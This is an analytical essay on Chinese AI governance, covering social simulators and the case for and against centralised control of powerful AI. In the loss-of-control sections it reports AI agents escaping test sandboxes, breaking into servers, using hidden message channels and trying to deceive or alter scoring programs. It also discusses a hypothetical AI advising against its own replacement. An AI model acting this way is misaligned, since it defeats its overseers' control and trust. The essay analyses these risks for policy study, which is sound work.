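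He and colleagues don't mention the Party when they define their three levels. Their examples of social values, "democracy, civilization, and the rule of law", are all among the twelve core socialist values that Chinese chatbots have to respect, though they may sound liberal to a foreign reader. (The word for civilization, 文明, is usually translated in the official list as "civility".) The researchers may have matched the list deliberately, or they may just have used familiar words, since the list is on posters all over China.

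The mathematics would work with almost any values. An agent's profile can include cultural norms, and the paper gives the example of individualism versus collectivism. If officials wanted agents to rank stability above privacy, developers could change the profile or supply suitable demonstrations. The design therefore makes it easy to build in the Party's values, and the Party has enough power over the institute to insist on this, though Hannas and colleagues haven't shown that it has done so.

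Their other main charge is that the project has become "a design for total management". They base this partly on the title of the October 2024 forum, which combined data, industry and social governance, and partly on two projects in the same zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei were bringing AI into Wuhan's factories and laboratories, while the Peking University group was simulating its society. Together these would affect most areas of life in the city. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the scheme to other places if it seems to work, and point out that an earlier national programme of support centres for technology firms began in Wuhan in 1987.

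Some of this evidence concerns a different institute. The slogan "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country" comes from Wuhan AI Research, an Academy-led institute that works on a large multimodal model, not the simulator. The PKU-Wuhan institute also has large ambitions. Its brochure shows the project expanding from communities to cities and then to "country and civilization". Peking University's *Artificial General Intelligence Centers* lists a related goal, a "civilization simulator" that would model how societies change and support policymaking.

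Zhu denies that the simulator is a city brain or a digital twin (a continuously updated copy of a city), but Hannas and colleagues think he is playing down the connection. Lyu's article supports them, since it describes the simulator as built on existing digital infrastructure. Zhu's own description is hardly more reassuring. He calls the simulator "a general-purpose intelligent agent on a social scale", and an agent in his theory has values and sets its own tasks, unlike Hangzhou's city brain, which adjusts traffic lights.

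The simulator can also be read more innocently, as a research tool. Social scientists struggle to repeat experiments, and the institute says it wants to open the simulator to researchers around the world, which would be unlikely if it were a secret instrument of control. This reading better fits the released software, whose known uses are school services and evacuation exercises. "Total management" is a reasonable description of what the project could become if officials connected it to live data and routinely acted on its advice.

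### Tsinghua's ten thousand residents

A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing has published much more detail about its own simulator. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of more than 10,000 agents, which had 5 million interactions with one another and with their surroundings. Each agent is a language model playing a resident, and language models are the kind of AI that Zhu wants to go beyond.

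The program keeps a record of each resident's age, job, money, memories and current needs. It also rates six emotions from 0 to 10 and friendships from 0 to 100. An agent that needs company might message a close friend or go to a café. The language model decides that it wants a café, but a formula from geography picks which one. The probability that an agent at place i goes to place j is

P_ij = (S_j / D_ij^β) / Σ_k (S_k / D_ik^β)

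where S is how attractive a place is, D is its distance, and β is how strongly distance puts people off. Suppose one café has an attractiveness of 6 and is 1 km away, and another has 12 and is 2 km away. If β is 2, the scores are 6 and 3, so the agent goes to the nearer café two times out of three. If β is 1, the scores are equal and so are the chances. The formula saves computing time and produces plausible journeys, but it also means that some of the realism comes from a well-chosen number and not from a simulated mind.

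Piao and colleagues used the agents to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability. They could interview or survey the agents, send them a storm warning, or reset an agent's mood or opinions during a run.

| | Wuhan simulator 1.0 | AgentSociety |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Data on 1.18 million residents | More than 10,000 agents |
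| How agents decide | Zhu's (C, U, V) framework | A language model with added emotions, needs and memory |
| Reported uses | School services, evacuation and neighbourhood pilots | Five simulated social experiments |
| Match with real data | No figures in the *Science* feature | Its developers claim a match in all five cases |

The journal *iFuture* accepted the study by Piao and colleagues in July 2026, after revisions. The claimed match is impressive if it holds up, but the simulated people are simple. In the version described in the study, they can't change jobs, borrow or invest, all of which matter when a government starts giving people a basic income. Their social life consists mostly of online messages. The team tested the simulated roads and buildings with a million travellers, at about 0.17 seconds per step, and tested the complete system, in which language models make the decisions,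 with 1,000 and 10,000 agents. AgentSociety's developers now recommend a second version, which may remove some of these limits.

Hannas and colleagues treat AgentSociety as a continuation of the Wuhan project and suggest that its interest in inflammatory messages "hints at where the project may be headed". Tsinghua helped with the Wuhan simulator, but the two systems use quite different agents, and researchers in democracies also study how angry messages spread. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, which two of the Tsinghua researchers, Jinghua Piao and Yong Li, wrote later, gives better reason for suspicion. They expect such software to turn from a research tool into infrastructure. The English summary says it will serve "major societal needs", while the Chinese version uses 国家重大需求 ("major national needs"), a standard phrase in state science policy.

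### Do simulated people predict real ones?

Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one. A language model's training data may include accounts of the original experiment, so its agents may just repeat the published result. Developers can also keep adjusting a simulator until its output matches that result. A harder test would be to freeze the software before a real policy change, publish its forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that next month will look like this one. Neither the *Science* feature nor the *Global Times* article mentions such a test in Wuhan.

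*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compared simulated behaviour with data from more than 15,000 people and found that agents often became "caricatured", rather than more lifelike, when they reasoned step by step about what their character would do. For example, an agent with the value of thrift might refuse every cup of coffee, even on a bad day when a thrifty person would buy one. This is worrying for any simulator that gives its residents explicit values, though the study is about language models and Zhu's agents might behave differently. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) takes the more general position stated in its title.

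Adding more agents doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose half of all residents would use a new metro line, but the model makes every agent 5 percentage points too likely to use it. Chance typically moves the result by about half a point with 10,000 agents, and by about 0.05 points with 1.18 million. The larger simulation's forecast looks extremely precise, but it is still 5 points, or 59,000 people, too high.

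How much this matters depends on the question. Engineers have simulated traffic and crowds for decades, and people leaving a burning building behave in fairly similar ways whatever their opinions. Even a simulator with crude agents would be useful for detecting that a staircase is too narrow. Predicting how residents would feel about a new school policy in five years is much harder, and Qian Xuesen himself expected only fairly short-term forecasts of society to work.

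### A forecast that defeats itself

Even an accurate simulator can fail once people hear its forecasts. Suppose 6,000 drivers cross a river every morning by bridge or tunnel. Either route takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 200 drivers on it. 4,000 drivers habitually take the bridge, so it takes 40 minutes, while the tunnel takes 30.

Every evening from Monday on, the city publishes a forecast for the next day, based on the traffic of the day just ended. Each morning the drivers start from their old habit, but for every minute by which the forecast favours one route, 200 of them switch to it.

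| Day | Forecast for the bridge | Drivers on the bridge | Bridge time | Tunnel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | 4,000 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Tuesday | 4,000 | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Wednesday | 2,000 | 6,000 | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

Tuesday's forecast would have been exactly right if the city had kept it secret. Because the city published it, 2,000 drivers avoided the bridge and made the tunnel the slow route. The simulator then used Tuesday's data to forecast Wednesday's traffic, but the new data made the forecast worse, and everyone ended up on the bridge.

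The city can publish a forecast that comes true. Let x be the forecast number of drivers on the bridge. The forecast difference between the routes is (x − 3,000)/100 minutes, so 2 × (x − 3,000) drivers will switch away from the bridge. The forecast is correct if x = 4,000 − 2 × (x − 3,000), which gives x = 3,333. The city announces that the bridge will be a little over three minutes slower, 667 drivers switch, and 3,333 remain.

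To find that number, the simulator has to predict how drivers will respond to its own forecasts. That depends on how much they trust it, which may well change after a morning like Wednesday's. If only 100 drivers switch for each minute, the same announcement leaves 3,667 on the bridge. The city could avoid the problem by keeping its forecasts secret, but then nobody outside the government could check them, and drivers would still react to whatever the city did about the traffic, such as closing a lane.

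### Choosing what to optimise

Suppose the simulator gets all of this right, and the district uses it to compare two transport plans. Plan A saves 90% of residents four minutes a day but adds 16 minutes for the other 10%, who lose their bus route, so the average resident saves two minutes. Plan B saves everyone one minute. The simulator will recommend A if it ranks plans by the average time saved, and B if it looks for a plan that leaves nobody worse off. Both rankings use the same correct forecasts, so someone would still have to choose between the two rules even with better data.

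The *Science* feature lists urban planning and emergency response among the things the simulator should improve, but an improvement for the average resident can be a loss for people on one bus route. The rule for weighing such gains and losses could be a default setting, or it could come from the values developers gave the simulated government, which in Zhu's framework has motives of its own, so an official may not notice that anyone has made the rule.

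The simulation's results also depend on the values that developers give the simulated residents. Officials might use the virtual town to find out whether people would accept more surveillance cameras. If the simulated residents have been given only a weak desire for privacy, they will accept the cameras, whatever the real residents of Optics Valley think.

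## Would central control make the arrival of powerful AI safer?

Officials who use a simulated town with badly chosen settings may make bad decisions, but they can change the settings or switch the software off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Chinese regulators have planned for that possibility since 2024, and the Party's main theory journal has now published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The usual official answer is more state supervision, but the official texts mostly don't discuss whether having one authority over AI would make the transition to very capable systems safer.

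### What officials have said about losing control

TC260, the standards committee that also sets the tests for chatbots, gave China's first official account of the danger in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The committee did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares this with the expanded framework that the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. In the newer scenario, the AI's intelligence first makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap. The regulator also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

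These frameworks are guidance and don't bind companies as a regulation would. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued more specific guidelines for agents. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws, so the phrase there seems to cover ordinary malfunctions as well as an AI that escapes.

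At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, quotes the speech at length in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* essay on building a safe and controllable AI system. He reads Xi's demand as a responsibility to be divided among government, companies, industry bodies and the public, because he thinks a single actor can hardly control the risks. High-risk systems would need audit records and people ready to take over.

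Two days after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on what people should keep for themselves. It argues that machines can help people analyse and compare, but can't judge for them what is fair or take responsibility in their place. That rules out an AI with authority of its own, but not one whose advice officials always follow.

The strongest warning came in mid-November. *Qiushi* itself published an article on an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and each generation speeds up the next. Such an AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the article as summarised by jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on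 existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. (Some Chinese readers also understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.)

The subject wasn't new to Chinese readers. In January, *People's Daily* had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the researcher Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), a report on risks and ethics in an age of superintelligence.

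### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, who introduced the phrase "intelligent governance" in 2019, is now minister of state security. In September 2026 he published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Chen Yixin's essay (2026) lists six risks:

1. Threats to political security, the official term for the safety of Party rule and of the political system. "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes, fake accounts and AI-written rumours.
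2. Cheaper and more automated cyberattacks.
3. Espionage and leaks, including by Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign chatbots.
4. Foreign monopolies over chips, models and standards.
5. Damage to social governance from biased algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws.
6. Changes in warfare.

Chen's list of threats does not include an AI that escapes human control. His closest point, made under social governance, is that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible. His remedies also start with the Party. *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, quotes his call to uphold the Party's overall leadership, with Party control of the internet and data, and so turn "the Party's leadership advantage" into effective governance of AI. He also wants a platform to monitor AI safety and regular guidance on risks for companies and government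 departments.

Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes the minister as seeing the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign rivalry. This is a fair description of his essay, but weaker evidence of what the whole leadership thinks. A security minister's job is to deal with hostile people, and his counterparts in other countries would also write about spies and hackers. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who gives the example of a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can correct it. A fake announcement like this could cause panic in any country.

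Political security and human control require different things from an AI. Censors might regard a chatbot that helps someone write a petition against a local official as a threat, even though it is completely under human control. A model that never mentions Tiananmen might be learning how to evade its operators' control. A regulator with limited staff has to decide whether to look for political threats or failures of human control.

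### Mastery over machines

Chinese scientists worried about uncontrollable AI before the regulators did. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* with Huang Tiejun and others. The paper traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. It proposes assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. It also proposes restricting the system's basic values during research, setting technical standards, and cooperating with other countries. A state could enforce these measures on many laboratories as well as on one.

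In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for many years, and Wang Pei defend some kinds of unequal relationship and argue that people should rule machines as masters rule slaves. The danger is that machines could become the masters. Somebody has to keep them subordinate, which gives a strong state a role. But ranking people above machines doesn't settle which people should give the orders. Courts, a licensing agency or an elected government could also enforce the ranking, so an argument for a single chain of command needs further premises.

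### The argument for one authority

The parts of an argument that central control would make the arrival of powerful AI safer are scattered through Party publications. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of essays in *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) credits the whole-nation system with concentrating resources on long, risky research and avoiding duplication. Chen Yixin treats Party leadership as an advantage in governing AI. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong Yan (2026) accuses the United States of letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety.

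Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Rivalry makes developers cut corners on safety.
2. One authority could stop them.
3. It would learn of a danger in time.
4. It would then choose to stop.
5. It would stay in command of the AI systems it relied on.

If any of these premises is completely false, the argument fails, at least as a case for a safe transition to systems more capable than people. If they are partly true, central control might reduce some risks and raise others.

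### Rivalry and cut corners

A developer that spends six more months on tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can catch up by dropping precautions.

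The model assumes that the teams can't make and enforce an agreement, and a central authority would change that. Feng Ji, the producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, described the same pressure in a November 2026 essay that ITHome (2026) summarised. He wrote that companies fear elimination if they are half a step slow, that countries fear falling behind, and that even someone who wants to prevent an "evil AI" ends up putting everything into a stronger "good AI".

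Zhong Yan's main example is a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws when the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on whether AI could destroy humanity, reports that outside investigators found the agents had traded information through an unapproved message channel and looked for ways to deceive or alter the scoring program. Zhong compares the agents to a student who runs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

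Zhong blames this on American policy, but the details of the case don't support that very well. OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions to measure the upper limit of their abilities, and a state laboratory would have to run similar tests. Chinese rules didn't prevent a similar problem either. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (an isolated environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times.

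Having several developers can also help. Hugging Face analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. If a single project had built every model, the investigators might have had no alternative.

Removing commercial competitors would not remove the pressure to move quickly either. Chongqing aims to meet the national target for AI use a year early, though no commercial rival forced it to. Officials competing for promotion can also cut corners, and a deadline set by the Politburo is probably harder to delay than one set by shareholders.

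### Five developers or one

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%.

If one central project replaced all five companies, it would be safer only if its own risk were below 9.6%. The project could be more than four times as dangerous as any one of the companies and still lower the overall risk.

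The 2% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 2% each, independent | 9.6% |
| Five developers at 2% each, with one shared cause that makes all fail or none | 2% |
| Five developers at 5% each because they are racing, independent | 22.6% |
| Three American developers at 2% each, and a Chinese project with no risk at all | 5.9% |
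| Three American developers at 4% each, and a Chinese project with no risk at all | 11.5% |

Assuming that the developers' risks are independent ignores the fact that developers copy one another. They read the same papers, train on similar data and use similar chips. If one hidden flaw would ruin all of them or none, five developers are no riskier than one, and the central project would have to get its risk below 2% to be safer. The assumption also ignores that an accident at one company may frighten the others into fixing the same fault, provided that they hear about it and the accident is small enough to survive. However, the calculation may understate the case for central control, because it fixes each developer's risk at 2% when a race might raise it.

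The last two rows matter more for China, because Beijing can merge Chinese developers but not American ones. If two of the five developers are Chinese, replacing them with a single national project lowers the total risk only if the project's own risk is below about 4%, the combined risk of the two. Even a perfectly safe project would leave the 5.9% risk from the American companies. If those companies saw the project as the start of an arms race and became careless enough to double their risk, the total would be higher than before the merger.

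All disasters also count equally in every row. A faulty model with four competitors may do limited damage before its customers leave, but the same fault would do more harm in a model used by every ministry, hospital and power company.

### The power to stop a developer

The claim that the Party can stop companies is better supported than most of the argument for central control. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could probably also order Alibaba or DeepSeek to suspend a training run.

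Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, since it also requires rooms full of computers and a lot of electricity. China banned it in 2021. University of Cambridge researchers who track mining locations saw China's recorded share of the world total fall to zero that summer, then return to about a fifth within months, apparently because miners had found ways to hide. The largest AI training runs should be harder to hide than mining because they need more specialised chips in fewer places, though smaller experiments would be easier to hide.

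An authority also needs rules that cover the right systems. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company uses only internally. But one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and a system could help design its own successor for months without having any public users. The leadership could order that the rules be extended to internal models, but fragmented authority below the Politburo would make the order harder to enforce. Chinese officials also cannot recall open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded.

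A government doesn't have to run the only AI project to be able to stop an experiment. In 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, proposed placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how quickly capabilities may grow, and monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the ability to interrupt them. They worry that automated research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, according to *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek report on their paper. They accept that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns might prevent this. Under their scheme, the state could stop an experiment while several companies stayed in business, which would provide most of the benefit that the central project promises on this point.

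### Learning of danger in time

A central authority can make rival laboratories disclose what they hide from one another, such as failed tests, near misses and the results of unfinished experiments. If three laboratories had each seen one odd incident, the authority could notice the pattern. Hinton and his co-authors want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast it progresses, and how much they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Chen Yixin's monitoring platform could collect the same information.

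But giving the state more power over AI doesn't help until safety tests improve, and the state's own experts acknowledge problems with measuring safety. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that regulators need to know how to measure, supervise and handle AI safety before they can "dare to regulate" it. Huanqiu reports in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026) that he argued today's generative AI has no certain safety boundary, because the computers it runs on will always contain flaws and the models learn from statistics. CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* the same month that safety testing was becoming more difficult and that traditional management methods fitted AI poorly.

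China also has little independent testing that companies can be compelled to undergo. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese institutions launched in 2025, is the country's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Its members include Tsinghua University and Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China in discussions with foreign safety bodies, and it can't order a company to hand over a model. China's standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside researchers testing open models. But The Straits Times observes that China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside companies.

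In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng argues that ordinary risk management focuses on the process and its result, and neglects who creates the risk and how harm passes to later generations. Weng would require transparent algorithms and data flows, set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case, and build in spare capacity so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system.

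The metaphor is a better argument against central control than for it. One state designed, built, ran and inspected the Chernobyl reactor. Soviet engineers had learned from a test at another plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which was supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Although the state had this information, three years later nobody had corrected the fault at Chernobyl, and the operators didn't understand how dangerous it was.

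After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials had hospitals report to them first, and police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned his colleagues. About three weeks after the reprimand, the leadership closed off the city of 11 million people. It could act easily once it decided to, but it had lost weeks. An engineer who finds that a prestigious national model gave deceptive answers in a test would face the same pressures as those doctors. Fear makes such reports unreliable, just as it does data on public opinion. There may also be less time to respond to an AI that can copy itself than to a virus.

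Private companies also hide bad news and have their employees sign agreements not to talk, but a rival, a journalist or a court may have a reason to expose them. In a single project, everyone who knows enough to complain works for the same employer.

### Choosing to stop

China's government has sometimes stopped technologies that it badly wanted. In March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear power plants, even though no Chinese reactor had failed. It didn't resume them until late the following year. The government might respond the same way to an AI accident abroad. The Party also has a reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, because staying in control is so important to it.

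The comparison with reactors breaks down, though, because pausing their construction didn't give the United States a decisive advantage. Chinese leaders who think powerful AI will determine which country is stronger could see a serious danger and still conclude that stopping would be worse. American leaders could reason the same way about China.

Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers are trying to catch up with American ones on self-improving AI. jacquesthibs writes that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a paper in which scientists in China set out five levels of self-improvement, ending with systems that improve the way they improve themselves.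 Experiments in self-improvement have had modest results so far. In one, an AI system slightly raised another model's test scores over four rounds of training. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". Hardware and real-world testing may hold it back, as he argues, but the developers are trying anyway, and there is no sign that the Party wants them to stop.

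American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, but Chinese technology bosses and officials said little publicly, as Sacha Halter observed in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026). Chinese executives might have doubts they can't voice, so their silence is hard to interpret. But if only the leadership can call for a pause, a pause depends on what very few people believe.

The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) predicted almost the opposite problem, that the Party's habit of control would hold Chinese AI back. "Controlled intelligence explosion" is the Australian analysts' phrase, not a Chinese policy. They describe a leadership that wants rapid breakthroughs without disruption. Both problems could exist in different parts of the system. Officials may be strict about what a chatbot tells the public and permissive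 about laboratory experiments, because only the chatbot can embarrass them right away.

An agreement with the United States would change the choice, since neither side would have to stop alone. Central control might help secure one, because a leadership that can bind every Chinese developer has more to offer in a negotiation. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The centre had held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with Brookings since 2019. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

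A pause that both sides could verify is still a long way off. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* describes the mistrust on each side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" make cooperation on regulation harder. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement. If he is right, Beijing would probably resist inspections, because foreigners checking a laboratory for dangerous experiments would also see how the state uses its models.

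### Staying in command of the adviser

The last premise is that the authority would remain in command of the AI systems it relies on. Even if it has done everything right up to this point, it will need AI to monitor other AI, since no human staff can read everything that thousands of agents write. It will also use AI to draft policy, run the simulators and rank the risks.

Yang Jianlei's essay offers one reason for confidence by describing AI as a tool for production, an extension of human labour and intellect with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. Zhong Yan's article explains how an unconscious tool can still get out of control. Zhong retells Bostrom's story of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which uses up the Earth's materials without any malice. He adds that an AI can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a path its designers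 never imagined, so the outcome may be unsafe even if everything people say to it is safe.

The usual safeguard is human approval, as in the May 2026 guidelines. The Lianhe Zaobao article adds that the people who approve an action must understand what the system is about to do, or they have little chance of finding a mistake.

Even officials who do understand may have good reason to stop objecting. Imagine a system that advises on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to close a railway station. It is right 98% of the time. An experienced official is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 decisions:

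| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 882 | 98 |
| System wrong | 18 | 2 |

The official and the system disagree in 116 cases, and the system is right in 98 of them. Without further evidence, the official should therefore side with the system every time. This is reasonable, because it leads to fewer mistakes than working alone. But all 20 of the system's errors then go through, including the 18 that the official had spotted, so the human check no longer catches any.

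The office could do better by investigating all 116 disagreements, but that requires time, evidence from outside the system, and officials who reach their own view before they see the recommendation. After some years of agreeing with the machine, the official's 90% may fall, and new staff may never reach it. Officials also have an incentive to agree with the system, because one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. This is the problem of responsibility that Chen Yixin mentions in passing.

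The example covers only ordinary, random mistakes. A system with a goal that its designers didn't intend could give excellent advice on railway stations for years but bad advice on whether the system itself should be replaced. Its 98% record would then give people a reason to trust the bad advice.

Feng Ji, who calls his idea a wild theory, thinks something like this has already begun. People still sign the decisions, he writes, but AI filters what they read, drafts the plans and weighs the costs, so it has already set the options they choose from without ever seizing control. He is also sceptical about switching AI off, because once power grids, finance and ordinary businesses run on computing, doing so would hurt the people who did it. His claim that AI may have been gradually taking control for four years is hard to test, since companies that adopt useful software would behave the same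 way whether or not he was right, but his point about how AI shapes decisions doesn't depend on that claim.

AI could guide many decisions and stay under human control, but only if the people in charge can recognise its errors and manage without it. A government could decide a random sample of cases without AI advice and compare the results. It could also appoint critics who don't depend on the system for information or promotion, and practise running hospitals and power stations with the system switched off. These measures cost money and slow government down, so an authority that adopted AI to govern faster will be tempted to drop them. A single authority that did so would have nobody to compare itself with. If there were several authorities, they might drop the measures too, but one that kept them would show the others what they had missed.

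## Concentrated power, consent and the chance to change course

Many of the objections so far concern possible failures, such as false figures, self-defeating forecasts, or officials who stop noticing a machine's mistakes. Suppose engineers and administrators solve all of these problems, so that the forecasts are accurate, innocent people rarely end up on police lists, and the leadership stays in command of its AI. People living under the system could still object that they never agreed to it, that their rulers no longer need them, and that nobody could replace those rulers if they turned out badly.

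### Coupons and consent

During the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, the organisers combined three million spectators' health codes, purchases and movements into digital profiles. Luo Biliang (2025) writes in *利维坦* ("Leviathan") that the system could warn of crowding and draw people elsewhere with discount coupons. Few spectators would object to a discount that kept them out of a crush, but officials could use the same profiles to draw people away from a square where residents were planning to protest about a demolition. Someone who took the coupon might be happy with the discount and never learn about the protest.

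The objection from consent tries to explain what is wrong in the second case. It has four premises:

1. Officials use AI to guide people towards certain ends, such as order or growth.
2. The people did not choose those ends.
3. They have no effective way to contest them.
4. Guiding people in this way wrongs them, even if it makes them better off.

The first premise simply describes the proposals. The second is true, but it is also partly true of democracies, where nobody personally chooses the traffic department's aims and half the voters may dislike the government. But those voters can campaign against the government, so the objection depends mostly on the third premise.

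Chinese people contest what officials do, and sometimes they win. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI in The Ideas Letter, describes how censors failed to prevent national outcries over food safety, medical malpractice and miscarriages of justice. Officials spend much of their time deciding which of these grievances to accommodate and which to suppress. But they consistently forbid independent organising, and the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's leadership.

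In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the pandemic health codes of 1,317 bank customers red. The customers wanted their frozen savings back, and some had come to the city to protest. A red code was meant for people who might be infected, and it barred its holder from public transport. After a national outcry, the city punished five officials. The customers could argue that the officials had broken the rules. Their case would have been much weaker if the rules had allowed officials to use health codes against protesters.

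### The defence from results

Defenders of one-party rule mostly dispute the fourth premise. In a 2013 TED talk, Eric X. Li, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, recalled being asked where an unelected party got its legitimacy and answering, "How about competency?" Daniel Bell, the co-author of *Just Hierarchy*, makes a fuller case in his 2015 book *The China Model*, where he defends political meritocracy, the idea that power should go to people of superior ability and virtue. He summarizes the Chinese version as "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top". Villagers elect local committees, provinces try out policies, and officials who have proved themselves rise to lead the country. Bell argues that such leaders can plan for people whom voters tend to neglect, including foreigners and future generations.

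The results are certainly impressive. The Ideas Letter puts the growth of China's economy between the late 1970s and the early 2020s at roughly a hundredfold. Many people also like being governed with data. Liu Yongmou and Tan Taicheng, two Chinese scholars of technology, cite a survey from 2020 in which more than nine in ten respondents wanted tools like the health code to play a larger part in health care, city government, travel and tourism. (People may be less than frank in such surveys, but the pandemic had also given them good reasons to value the tools.)

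But even if the results are good on average, the people who are harmed can still object. The Ideas Letter reports some estimates that the authorities have detained up to a tenth of Xinjiang's 11 million non-Han people since 2016. A new railway in Sichuan doesn't compensate those detainees. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under authoritarian governments and stayed prosperous after they became democracies, so even a country that owes its growth to such a government may not need to keep it.

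AI creates two further difficulties for this defence. First, a government that can change what people want can also make them satisfied with what it gives them, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence that it governs well. Second, meritocracy justifies the rulers by their superior judgement. If officials mostly follow software's recommendations, it is harder to see why the Party's officials in particular should be in charge of that software.

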